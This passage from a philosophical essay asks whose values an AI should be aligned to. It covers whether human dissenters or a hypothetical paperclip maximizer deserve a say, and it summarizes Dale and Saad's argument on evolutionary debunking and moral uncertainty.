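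If likely agreement is the reason for including people, Inés loses her say, since hardly anyone's idealized values would agree with hers. The argument was about people like her, but this reason covers only those who would have wanted the same future anyway and so didn't need protection.

The programmers have no prudential reason to include her either. She can't sabotage the project or start a war, so they would lose nothing by ignoring her. If a hostile general with an army held the same opinions, however, they would have to consult him.

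Kinship is the most promising of these grounds because it covers every human, however strange or weak. But it supports care better than it supports a vote. A family may house and feed an uncle who despises everything they value without asking him what to do with their savings. If Inés is a distant cousin in the family of humanity, she can expect food, medicine and kindness, but kinship doesn't oblige her relatives to leave any galaxies empty for her. Kinship also comes in degrees, so, like species loyalty, it gives the programmers an excuse to put their own relatives first.

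If a person deserved a say by meeting any one of the grounds, Inés would still depend on kinship alone. Combining the grounds would therefore help her only if kinship can support a say by itself.

The reversed argument thus implies that some humans lose their claim to shape the future, though they may keep a claim to decent treatment. Plenty of people could accept this. They might say that they never thought Inés should have a galaxy's worth of emptiness, and that they included everyone in the formula because most people are reasonable. That position is consistent, and perhaps a more honest account of what many supporters of inclusion believe, but those who hold it should no longer describe inclusion as fairness toward people who disagree with them.

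Realists and anti-realists should treat the feeling of absurdity differently. For a realist, it is evidence about a fact, but it can be misleading, as it was for the men who saw no need for women to vote. For an anti-realist, there is no independent fact to be mistaken about, so the feeling is itself one of the attitudes that determine what she ought to do. Her discomfort at ignoring Inés is another, and she has to decide which of the two she would keep on reflection.

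### Whether human values deserve to be the target

So far, both sides have mostly assumed that human values are a decent target and asked who else should share the future. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question that assumption. They note that technical AI safety proposals often assume AIs should follow human preferences. Some people are sociopaths or sadists, and Dale and Saad think humanity's moral record suggests that an AI following human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

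They list several other possible targets. An AI might follow the preferences of all moral patients, which would directly include a conscious maximizer's preferences if the maximizer is a moral patient. It might follow the result of a fair procedure, or aim at something described in moral terms, such as benefiting every sentient being. Or its makers might tell it to do whatever the true moral theory recommends, and let it work out which theory that is. Under that instruction, humans and machines would have only the privileges that the true theory gave them.

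Their main subject is what philosophers call evolutionary debunking arguments. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have any justification for it. Philosophers who make debunking arguments compare evolution to the pill. They claim that natural selection shaped many of our values, and that it favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, regardless of moral truth.

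Human privilege is an obvious candidate for this treatment. Dale and Saad imagine that people are biased against digital minds and so leave those minds' preferences out when deciding what an AI should aim at. If we have this bias only because of the partners our ancestors had to cooperate with, and not because we have noticed that digital minds matter less, the exclusion loses its justification. The same reasoning could also undermine the reversed argument, because the feeling that including a machine is absurd may come from the same source.

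If an evolutionary explanation undermines belief in human privilege, it may also undermine the fairness-based argument for including AI systems. Evolution may have favoured our ideas about fairness because they helped groups to cooperate and survive, and Dale and Saad say that this could bear on which procedures really are fair. They make a related point about an AI that learned to reject speciesism because speciesism grew out of tribal feeling. The AI might go on to reject other things with the same origin, perhaps including the well-founded belief that friends and family are important.

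Debunking arguments also don't support the maximizer's goal. They work by removing the justification for a belief, and the maximizer wants paperclips without believing that they are good. Showing that human moral beliefs are unreliable would therefore weaken the human position without strengthening the machine's. If, as in the most sweeping version, evolution has corrupted all our values beyond repair, then humans know no more about what is good than the maximizer does, and nobody can judge between them. Dale and Saad think such global arguments are probably the least plausible kind, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so much of what one believes.

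According to Dale and Saad, anti-realism only partly protects moral beliefs from this evolutionary challenge. If moral facts depend on human attitudes, evolution can't have led those attitudes away from the facts. But Dale and Saad consider a simple anti-realist view on which something is right if people would still endorse it after full reflection. A person who believes that wasting food is always wrong might drop the belief once she learned how it evolved. The belief would then be false even on this view, and its evolutionary origin would be evidence against it. The same could be true of the belief that humans are privileged. An anti-realist who wants to keep that belief has to expect that she would still hold it after learning where it came from.

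Debunking arguments are very controversial, and a successful one usually makes people less confident in a belief rather than proving it false. What they should do then depends on how they handle moral uncertainty. Suppose a debunking argument lowers someone's confidence that the machine has no claim to a galaxy from 90% to 60%. Under My Favorite Theory, she should act on whichever theory she finds most credible, so she would still give the machine nothing. If her confidence fell to 45%, she would owe it the whole galaxy. Another approach is to multiply what is at stake under each theory by her confidence in that theory. She might then give up one galaxy in twenty billion even at 90%, if humans would lose almost nothing and withholding it would be a serious wrong if the machine's claim were valid. This approach requires her to compare how bad a mistake would be under different moral theories,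 which Dale and Saad count as one of its unsolved problems.
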